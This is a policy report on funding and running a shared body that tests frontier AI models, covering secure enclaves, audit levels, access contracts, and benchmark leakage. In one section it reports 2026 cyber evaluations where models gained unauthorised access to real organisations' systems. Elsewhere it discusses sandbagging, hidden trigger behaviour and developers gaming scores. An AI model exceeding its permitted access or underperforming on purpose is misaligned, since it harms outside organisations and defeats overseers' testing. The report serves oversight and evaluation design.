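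In its early years, METR received compute credits and non-public access from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies but did not yet have formal arrangements and access commitments with them, according to a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. A jointly governed body could write such commitments into its founding agreement.

### Nvidia's pledge and the AI Biosecurity Lab

Two large pledges of in-kind support followed in Britain in October 2026. On 14 October the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing time worth $250 million over five years for research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, enough to keep about 1,900 processors running continuously at the illustrative rent of $3 per processor per hour.

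Nvidia will fund the computing time, but researchers will use machines in Britain that belong to cloud companies in Nvidia's partner programme. This separation between donor and host is useful because Nvidia doesn't have to see what runs on the machines. It is incomplete, though, because the hosts buy their processors from Nvidia. The choice of providers, the technical design and the commercial terms were still open when Nvidia made the announcement. The programme will also include research that uses Nvidia's own software for running agents securely. A testing body that accepted a gift like this would want to check that it could use other software.

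Nvidia's announcement of computing time for UK AI safety research doesn't name the AI Security Institute as a recipient. Most of the support is for the wider British research community, and a share goes to Imperial College London and to two laboratories led by Oxford and University College London. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* might suggest otherwise, because it mentions the institute as part of Britain's ambitions.

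The second pledge, ten days later, was for the new AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that the British government is setting up to detect biological threats and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government will contribute £100 million. News reports such as CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* describe the companies' share as up to £200 million of model credits, but The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* gives a fuller description, in which OpenAI will provide £100 million in compute and model credits, as well as access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

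So the companies' contributions could make up two-thirds of the lab's announced resources. But unlike the government's money, credits can be spent only with the developer that issued them. The words "up to" also allow Anthropic to give less.

This dependence is probably acceptable for the lab, whose main job is to use AI against disease, because it doesn't ordinarily have to judge OpenAI, one of its donors. An evaluation body with the same funding would get most of its resources from two of the companies it tests, and they could stop or slow the supply. If it accepted credits at all, it could ask for a fixed amount several years in advance and keep enough cash to replace them.

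### Public money for the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute gets most of its resources from the British state. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* allocates it £240 million. If this covers the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30, as the science ministry's wider research budget does, it comes to £60 million a year. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026, which would raise the total by half.

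That makes it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates cutting-edge models (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). The extra £120 million, about $160 million, would pay for 400 of the $400,000 campaigns. The institute will spend much of the money on people, but it can clearly afford tokens at ordinary prices.

Its computing arrangements also differ from METR's. When the government founded the institute in 2023, it promised priority access to Britain's public AI supercomputers, which include Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. Priority matters because the main drawback of a shared public machine is the wait to use it. A private body without such a promise would have to apply for access like other users.

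Public computing also has ties to the industry. Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia processors, although a company has far less control over how a chip is used if it sells the chip than if it hosts it. In the United States, the National Science Foundation's pilot for a national AI research resource, launched in 2024, included computing donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. An evaluator therefore needs to check who provides the machines in a public programme before using them.

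Because Britain provides its institute's money and computing power, a developer can't punish the institute by withdrawing a subsidy, though this support doesn't give the institute access to closed models. A jointly governed body could get similar protection from a cash reserve like FINRA's, which members could fund through dues or a levy on their computing.

### The misconfigured tests of 2026

Having an outside company run the test environment does not guarantee that tests stay contained, even though such a company has no model to protect. Several accidents in 2026 happened in environments that an outside company had provided. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that models had reached real organisations' systems from tests that should have stayed inside a simulation. All three cases involved Irregular, an independent company that tests AI models' hacking abilities.

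Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed account. After OpenAI revealed the separate Hugging Face incident in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but the environment was connected because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company had noticed.

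Anthropic acknowledged that both it and its contractor could have checked the connections and logs more carefully, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious logs.

Meta described its case differently. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reported on 5 August that Meta's spokesperson attributed the access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular replied that this was exactly the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and that the model had not broken out of a secure environment. Meta said that Irregular had notified it of the breach, and promised a full account once it had the facts.

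OpenAI had disclosed its own case a day earlier. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models were mistakenly able to reach the internet during an evaluation connected with Irregular, and that one of them mistook a real website for a fictional target with the same name. Hamit doesn't say whether OpenAI blamed itself or the contractor.

Anthropic treated responsibility for a fault as shared, while Meta attributed what Irregular considered the same fault to the contractor. This suggests that nobody had clearly settled who would check the connection before a test began. A jointly governed body that hires a contractor could name that person in the contract and require a second person, who did not build the environment, to try to reach the internet from inside it before every campaign.

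These cases undermine the assumption that an environment is safe because it is independent of the developer. A contractor can report a model's score honestly and still misconfigure the network. However, the cases don't prove that outside environments are more dangerous than a developer's own. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that total covers many environments, and Anthropic doesn't give separate totals for Irregular's and its own. The Hugging Face incident also shows that a model can get out of an isolated environment even when no one has mistakenly given it outside access.

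They also show a danger specific to shared testing. Three competing developers relied on the same supplier, and all three had the same kind of accident. If a jointly governed body ran every member's tests in one standard environment, a single mistake could affect them all. But the body could also suspend every member's tests the day it learned of such a fault, and tell the affected organisations itself. In this case, Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and the other two companies' disclosures came more than a week later.

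Freedman and Hadfield (2026) are mainly concerned with disclosure. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, they point out that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to reveal them. They have an interest in making this case, since they are promoting a bill to license independent verification organisations and Andrew Freedman runs an organisation that advocates this kind of oversight, but their point is sound. A contractor usually owes its report to the client, whereas a body that runs its own environment can decide in advance to publish any accident, whichever member's model caused it.

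### What it takes to run an environment safely

With that control, the body would also take on the security work. METR took security seriously and still had its key stolen. In February 2026 it described six levels of confidentiality, codenames for unreleased models, and access rules that let researchers read only the logs they were authorised to see. The theft began the next month. A researcher had put the key on a personal machine rented from Amazon, and a fault in an application there left it open to the internet.

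In May a second group of attackers probed METR's public systems. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a way to read a database of unpublished evaluation data, including data from sensitive models that should not have been stored there. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes that the attackers never discovered it and that nobody took sensitive information in either incident.

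METR has since hired a head of security, begun planning to recruit a full-time security engineer, expanded its work with an outside security firm, and separated its public applications from its internal systems. A jointly governed body would be a more attractive target, because it might hold unreleased results from several developers. It should budget for a security team before a cluster. Owning the hardware would not have prevented either of METR's incidents or the open connections in Irregular's tests, because all of them came from how people had set up the software and the network.

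## How can the body test models that belong to its members?

A developer can't cancel stolen model weights the way METR could cancel its stolen key. A shared evaluation body therefore needs ways to test its members' models without keeping copies of them.

### Why members will seldom hand over their weights

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and suspect that many other cases aren't public. A member that struggles to protect its own weights has good reason to doubt that a new organisation would protect them better.

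Members also have commercial secrets to protect. Someone who examines a model's weights can learn its size and architecture, and a rival could train its own model on an unreleased model's answers. Rivals in a jointly governed body vote on its budget and may lend it engineers.

If the body stored every developer's weights, a single break-in could expose all of their models. Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, Tabassi and Duffy predict in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a shared body would become "one of the world's highest-value espionage targets" just by having access to every laboratory's unreleased models. Refusing to store weights would make the body a less attractive target, but spies would still want its login keys and its findings about what each model can attack.

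The body could leave the most sensitive tests to the state. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine evaluation systems in other industries and recommends that public bodies take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests, and that private evaluators do black-box tests under public oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors for the US government's tests of hacking ability. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. A jointly governed body could pass its most sensitive tests to such a centre, but would then have less say over what the centre tested and published.

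### From a public interface to the weights themselves

The body can test a member's model through a public interface, which gives it the same product that customers get. If the model breaks into a test network, it clearly has that ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3 percent, and a more skilful tester might do far better. The body also can't test a model this way before its release, or easily tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it.

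A developer can let the body test a model without its safeguards while keeping the weights. It can switch off the filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers, and provide a "helpful-only" version of the model that it hasn't trained to refuse. Testing this version shows how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed. The body should also test the protected model. Suppose the helpful-only version completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks and the protected one completes 2. The 40 shows what the model can do, and the drop to 2 shows how well the safeguards worked against this particular set of attacks.

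An interface gives testers little help in recognising sandbagging, where a model does badly on purpose, even if the model's safeguards have been removed. The body also has to take the developer's word that this "helpful-only" version is as capable as the version to be released.

Deeper access on the member's own machines can help with sandbagging. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any process on a model without copying its weights. They could retrain the model and compare its behaviour before and after, change its internal activity to see how its answers shift, or search for trigger phrases that set off hidden behaviour.

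To protect the member's secrets, evaluators could use monitored laptops or work on the company's premises. Brundage and his co-authors also suggest the "clean teams" that companies use in mergers, which see confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. But the member can still watch the work on its own machines, and the evaluators have to trust that it has loaded the right model.

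Neutral hardware could solve both problems. It might be a guarded room at a public laboratory or a secure enclave in a rented data centre. In a guarded room, evaluators can explore freely, but security depends on the people who work there. In an enclave, the processor enforces the rules, and only results that both sides have agreed on can leave. An enclave therefore suits a fixed test better than an open-ended investigation, in which evaluators may have new questions after each result.

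### How much assurance an audit gives

The kind of access auditors get is only one factor in how far outsiders can trust a result. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which also account for how much time auditors have and how much of the company they can examine.

| Level | Typical access | Time | Rough cost | What auditors can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interface to several versions, with filters on or off | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that take great skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
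| 2 | Some internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Weights and internals of all models, and authority to examine anything | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
| 4 | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

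Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think auditors could reach level 3 in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 at best, and only if serious investment starts soon.

The levels give a shared body a simple way to tell readers how far to trust a report, but each one combines several things that can vary separately. A team with full access to the weights for two weeks would have the access of level 3 and the timetable of level 1. The label "black-box" also understates the access at level 1, which includes the model's working text and next-word probabilities. Tlaie and Farrell count such probabilities as grey-box access. A body that tested a model through an ordinary customer account would have less access than level 1 requires.

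The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain. Many of its contributors work for organisations that carry out or promote outside assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations would benefit from demand for longer audits. This doesn't make the levels wrong, but developers and their customers may want a say in how much assurance is worth paying for.

The planned Standards Authority would have trouble going beyond level 1. Hassabis's proposed 30 days before release might be enough for level 1, but level 2 takes months, so the body would need access while the developer was still training the model. Level 3 requires that the company under audit not pay the auditors. If three members funded the body equally, the tested company would still pay a third of the cost of each test and its rivals would pay the rest. That is better than the company paying its auditors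 directly, but it doesn't meet the condition.

### A test in a secure enclave, step by step

An enclave lets two parties that don't trust each other run a test together. The steps below mostly follow the design in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). The first and last steps adapt that design to a body that tests models before release.

1. The body and the member agree on what may leave the enclave, such as one score for each dangerous ability. The member calculates a digital fingerprint of the weights and gives it to the body. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint, but nobody can work out the weights from it.
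2. The enclave starts up with software that both sides have inspected and creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. Anyone can lock a file with the public key, but only the enclave can unlock it.
3. The chip signs a statement about which software it is running and which public key belongs to the enclave. This is remote attestation. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the recipient checks that the signature traces back to the chip's maker, that the software matches an approved version, and that the statement includes a random number the recipient has just sent. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old statement.
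4. The member encrypts the weights and the body encrypts its test program and questions. Both send their files to the enclave, and neither can read the other's.
5. The enclave calculates fingerprints of everything it has received, and the body checks the model's against the one from step 1. The test then runs in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the enclave, so that a malicious program can't interfere with the fingerprints.
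6. Only the agreed result leaves. The enclave signs a statement that links it to the fingerprints of the model, the program and the questions, and publishes this statement in a public log.
7. When the member releases the model, the body compares its fingerprint with the one in the log.

The fingerprint from step 1 lets the body detect if a member later substitutes a weaker model for the test. It can't reveal that a member committed to a weaker model from the start, so the comparison at release is essential.

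In the published design, only a single overall result leaves the enclave. This protects both sides' secrets, but a score without its log can mislead, as in Kapoor's flight-booking example. The two sides could agree to also release the full logs, encrypted so that only the body can read them.

A malicious test program could hide pieces of the member's model weights in the logs. At four bytes per token, the 20 billion tokens generated by the campaign in the earlier example would produce about 80 gigabytes of text, enough to hold 8 percent of a one-terabyte model. Releasing only a random sample of the logs would reduce this risk, as would letting a third party inspect the test program.

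### What the trials cost

Schnabl and his co-authors built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks, which test general knowledge, text summarising and toxic answers. Amazon's enclaves run on ordinary processors and have limited memory, so they compressed the model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16.

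The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs large models. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and 12 cents on the GPU, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much. The paper gives the extra cost over a GPU as 21.7 times, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

At these prices, the 20-billion-token campaign would cost $1.16 million in the enclave and $24,000 on the GPU, even though the model is tiny by current standards. One enclave would take about 344 years to complete the campaign, so the body would need about 4,200 enclaves to finish in 30 days.

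These figures come from a deliberately basic setup and overstate what enclaves need to cost. Some GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own secure enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues think a finished system built on them could cost as little as five times as much as ordinary GPU use. At that rate, the same campaign would cost $120,000.

The closest thing to a real evaluation is a trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. They used H100 enclaves to protect both the model and the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that, as of January 2026, they had tried this only on small systems that Anthropic wasn't offering to customers.

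Size is a serious obstacle to testing models in enclaves, because a frontier model runs on many chips at once. The Llama researchers wrote in 2025 that GPU enclaves could not yet cover several GPUs together, though chipmakers may have fixed this since. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a trusted report from one chip may give auditors too little information about a job spread over many, and that the extra encryption could slow some work unacceptably. For now, a shared body could use enclaves for small models and short tests, and the member's machines for the largest models.

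### Is the released model the one that the body tested?

The body can download an open model's weights and calculate their fingerprint itself. A closed model stays on the developer's servers. If the developer publishes a matching fingerprint, this shows only that the developer has the file. It could still be running a different model for customers.

Enclaves could close this gap if the developer also used them to serve customers. In the same researchers' design, each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the model, the question and the audit result. Serving customers this way would be very expensive at the prototype's prices, and a member is unlikely to move its whole business into enclaves for the sake of a shared body.

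The body could look for statistical differences instead, a method that *Frontier AI Auditing* includes at level 2. The body would ask both models the same questions many times and compare how often each answer appears. If the tested model gives a certain answer 60 percent of the time and the released one 50 percent, about 400 answers from each are enough to detect the difference four times out of five. Using many different questions would make the check much more sensitive. The body can do this through ordinary customer accounts, which the developer may not recognise as the body's.

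A mismatch can have an innocent cause. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes its fingerprint completely even if its behaviour barely changes. Schnabl and his colleagues address this by compressing the model inside an enclave, which then certifies that the compressed version came from the original.

A certificate of origin doesn't show that the compressed and full versions of a model are equally capable. In one trial, a compressed Llama model answered 51.4 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly and the full one 58.9 percent, though the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. A body that tested only the compressed version could underestimate a dangerous ability.

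### What the fingerprint leaves out

A product can become more dangerous even if the model's weights stay the same. A developer might change the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before every conversation), relax a filter, or give the model a new tool such as a web browser. Brundage and his co-authors call such changes configuration drift, and none of them alters the fingerprint of the weights. They also warn against testing only the best-behaved model in a company's range, because staff may be using a more powerful version with fewer safeguards.

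Newer designs include more in the signed statement. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the enclave links each output to the weights, the inputs and a fixed system prompt. A member could also include its filters and list of tools, but it may change these every week, and each change would produce a new fingerprint. The body would then have to decide which changes require a new test. It could require one whenever the member adds a tool or weakens a filter, but not for small changes of wording.

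Enclaves also require trust in the chipmaker, since everyone relies on its signature. In the Llama trial this was Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, and in the H100 trial it was Nvidia. These companies have a lot to lose from faking a signature, so a design flaw seems the more likely problem. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, for example by working out secrets from how long a calculation takes.

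The body could run the same test in enclaves from two hardware makers. Suppose each enclave has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are unrelated. Someone could fake both results only if both enclaves were flawed, a 0.01 percent chance. But the chance that at least one could leak the weights or the questions rises to about 2 percent. Members may well object to a second enclave because of this added risk to the secrets, even though it makes the result easier to believe.

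### Contracts that make access dependable

None of this technology helps if a member refuses to load its model. Nguyen and colleagues observe that companies now grant access at their own discretion, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. A company can therefore threaten to refuse access to each new model unless the evaluator makes concessions.

One proposal is to put several years of funding and model access in the same agreement, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either one. The access would include models that the company uses only internally. In a shared body, a member that blocked a test would be breaking the agreement that also sets its dues, so the other members would have a reason to object.

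The agreement has to be specific, because a member can obstruct a test without refusing it outright. It should list the versions that the member must provide, including one without safeguards, and set the minimum number of requests per hour that the member must allow. It should also set a start date, name an engineer who will answer questions, and include a quick way to settle disputes. Brundage and his colleagues recommend independent mediation. With only 30 days before release, the mediator would have to decide within two or three days.

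A court case over access could easily outlast the model, so the penalty for refusing access should apply automatically. The easiest penalty to impose is publicity. In financial auditing, auditors who can't get enough evidence may have to qualify their opinion or decline to give one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that AI auditors draw similar negative conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. The body could commit to publishing what it asked for, what the member refused, and which dangers it therefore couldn't rule out.

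A member could still leave the body to avoid a bad result. To discourage this, the agreement could require members to keep providing access to their models for a year or two after giving notice, which would cover at least one more major release.

### Legal rights of access in Europe and the United States

A law could make access compulsory, though the body itself might not benefit. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check whether its provider is obeying the Act, if the documents the Commission has requested aren't enough. It can also investigate large-scale risks from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel.

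Under Article 92, the Commission can demand access to a model through an interface or other suitable technical means, including source code. It must state its reasons and set a deadline. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to impose these fines was due to take effect in August 2026. Article 92 is designed for investigations, so it doesn't provide for routine testing before each release.

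The Commission may also appoint outside experts to do the work, but they must be independent of AI providers. An evaluation body whose board is controlled by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to meet that condition.

In the United States, access to models before release is still voluntary at the federal level. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified process to identify models with advanced hacking abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before they release such a model to selected partners. A shared body testing in the same month would have to compete with the government for the developer's engineers.

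The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require a yearly outside audit of developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Auditors would have a legal right to timely access to all the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, but the developer could require them to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies.

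Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the government. Any security rules a company imposed on the organisation would have to be narrowly tailored, and the organisation's report would have to describe any significant limits on its access. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says these organisations would have access "at any time", but the bill requires only timely access on request, which leaves more room for delay.

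Neither access clause mentions handing over weights. A 2025 Senate bill would go further and require developers to give the Department of Energy their weights, code and training data on request, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* adds that developers would have to comply before releasing a model, even an open one.

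The FRONTIER Act would also be a problem for jointly governed bodies, because a verification organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence. Developers also could not hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. The planned Standards Authority would probably not qualify for a licence, since its members would fund and govern it. It could still write standards for licensed organisations to use, but it would need its own contracts to test anything.

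The bill was still far from becoming law at the end of November. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version. It would leave stricter state laws in force, expand independent verification and let federal officials order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not released the full text by 29 November.

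Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte, a Republican, had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan, a Democrat, might go ahead without him. Her party won control of both chambers in the November elections. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new one convenes on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

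## Who should hold the test questions, the results and the records?

A legal right to test a model is much less useful if the developer already has the questions. In the best-documented case, OpenAI paid for a test, owned its questions, and then announced an impressive score on it for one of its models.

### FrontierMath, a test that OpenAI owned

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced it in November 2024, and more than 60 mathematicians contributed. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post by a contractor on the project, the mathematicians signed confidentiality agreements and could not email each other about the problems or write them up in online editors. The contractor believed that most of them expected Epoch to keep the problems entirely private.

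On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed that it could solve about 25 percent of the problems. Epoch released a new version of its paper the same day and thanked OpenAI for its support, which it had not done in the first four versions. The arrangement became a public controversy in January 2025 and was covered in news reports such as *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025).

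OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It could read the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising as a held-out set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else.

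Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name the company as its sponsor. It asked before the November announcement and got permission only ahead of the o3 launch. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, replying to the contractor's post, wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the problems. But Epoch later said it could have told contributors that an AI company was paying. Both accounts can be true if the contract protected only OpenAI's identity. In that case Epoch could have warned every contributor, but by Besiroglu's account it told only some.

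The suspicion that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems remains unproven. OpenAI denied training on them or using them to guide the model's development, though its agreement with Epoch not to train on them was only verbal. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on the held-out problems. Epoch was still developing those problems, although Besiroglu had written as if they already existed.

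Some readers of the post worried that OpenAI could have had an advantage over its rivals without breaking its promise. A developer that can run a test whenever it likes can use the scores to choose between experimental versions of a model, even if it never trains on the questions. Rivals can't do this without the questions, and Epoch did not give the questions to other AI companies.

Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose sponsors publicly without being asked. OpenAI still owns the problems, including the held-out set, for which it receives the problems but not the solutions. This is weaker than full secrecy, but OpenAI would see the problems anyway whenever Epoch ran them on one of OpenAI's closed models.

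A shared evaluation body could avoid this dependence fairly cheaply. One reader of the post guessed from job advertisements that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The Standards Authority's founders could easily give it that much in cash and let it own the questions.

### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

A developer can also influence a result without owning any questions, if it can choose which scores become public. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Chatbot Arena, a popular website for ranking AI models. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site calculates scores from the votes with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents.

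The researchers combined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that companies could test several unreleased variants at once and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants in one month shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 variants on the main site in early 2025, while the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

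The model with the published score might also differ from the one customers got. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please human voters.

A company that tests several variants of a model and publishes only the best score tends to overstate the model's performance, even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose it submits ten equally good variants, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score is the one with the most favorable error, which is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the published score is on average about 15 points too high.

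| Variants tested | Average highest error, in standard deviations | Average gain if the error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 |

Going from 10 variants to 50 adds only about 7 points to the gain. Collecting four times as many votes per variant does more to fix the problem, because it halves the error and therefore the gain.

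Singh and her co-authors tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other companies' models ranked between them. They then submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The margins of error were roughly 20 to 30 points each way, so chance alone, rather than any difference in quality, could explain either gap. A company that publishes the higher score still benefits from that chance.

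Arena, as the operators now call themselves, replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could use it. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, more than it had helped OpenAI or xAI test. The paper acknowledges that many of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

The operators were right to object to the paper's simulated gain. Its size depended on a spread of scores that the researchers chose, and the paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the table above, this implies a random error of about 5 points, which is plausible with that many votes.

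Arena also pointed out that the gain disappears as visitors cast fresh votes on the chosen model. If a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. But Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first response didn't address cherry-picking. Fresh votes correct the published score but don't reveal how the discarded variants did.

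In a safety test, the developer would want the lowest score. Suppose a model really completes 30 percent of a set of dangerous tasks, and each test has a random error of 10 percentage points. If the developer ran the test ten times and published only the lowest score, readers would see about 15 percent on average. Unlike the website, a safety test has no stream of new votes to correct the published score later.

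Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and cap the number of variants a developer can test at once, perhaps at three. An evaluation body could go further by recording each test in a public register before it starts. If the developer then chose one variant to release, the body could retest it on new questions and publish that score too.

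### How questions leak

When a test runs on a member's machines, the member can read every question, because prompts normally sit unencrypted in memory, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. A company that saves conversations to improve its models could also collect the test questions without intending to cheat.

The oldest defence is a held-out test set. It works best when developers submit their models for testing where the questions are held. NIST, the US standards agency, uses this approach in a programme that tests volunteers' models on unseen data in a closed environment. If the evaluator instead sends the questions to a developer's model, the set is fully held out from that developer only the first time it is used.

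Fresh questions solve that problem if the body can afford to keep writing them. The body can also use them to check the old ones. A model that correctly answers 80 percent of last year's questions but only 60 percent of equally hard new ones was probably trained on some of last year's, or on very similar ones. But it is difficult to make sure the new questions are equally hard.

Contracts are cheaper, but an evaluator can rarely check whether a promise not to store its prompts has been kept. Google has long relied on zero-logging rules and contracts, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). One reader of the FrontierMath post argued that if a whistleblower came forward, breaking a written promise would at least carry more legal risk than breaking a verbal one. An evaluation body should therefore get the promise in writing, but still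 assume the questions may leak.

Encrypted execution in a secure enclave hides the questions while the test runs and relies less on promises. Google tried it in 2026 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the test as the first to protect one organisation's private model of this class and another's secret benchmark at the same time. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, used secret prompts from MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium, and that Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The setup hid the prompts and the model's responses from Google and the weights from the evaluators.

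The new test went well beyond OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute, which used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. But the new test ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators still depended on Google to keep the machines running.

### How MLCommons keeps its prompts secret

MLCommons is a useful precedent for the planned Standards Authority because it tests the products of companies that help run it. Its board includes people from large and small companies and from universities. Employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia helped develop its safety benchmark, AILuminate, which grades models from Google and Meta, among others. Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, appears among the benchmark's authors as a Google employee.

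*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 24,000 prompts designed to get a chatbot to say something harmful in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Three outside suppliers each wrote about a third of the prompts. MLCommons owns all of them, and its contracts forbid the suppliers from licensing the same prompts to anyone else.

MLCommons keeps 12,000 prompts secret for official tests. Another 12,000 form a practice set that developers can request, and a tenth of this set is public. MLCommons also has reserve prompts that it can swap into the official set while watching for signs that a model has learned the old ones.

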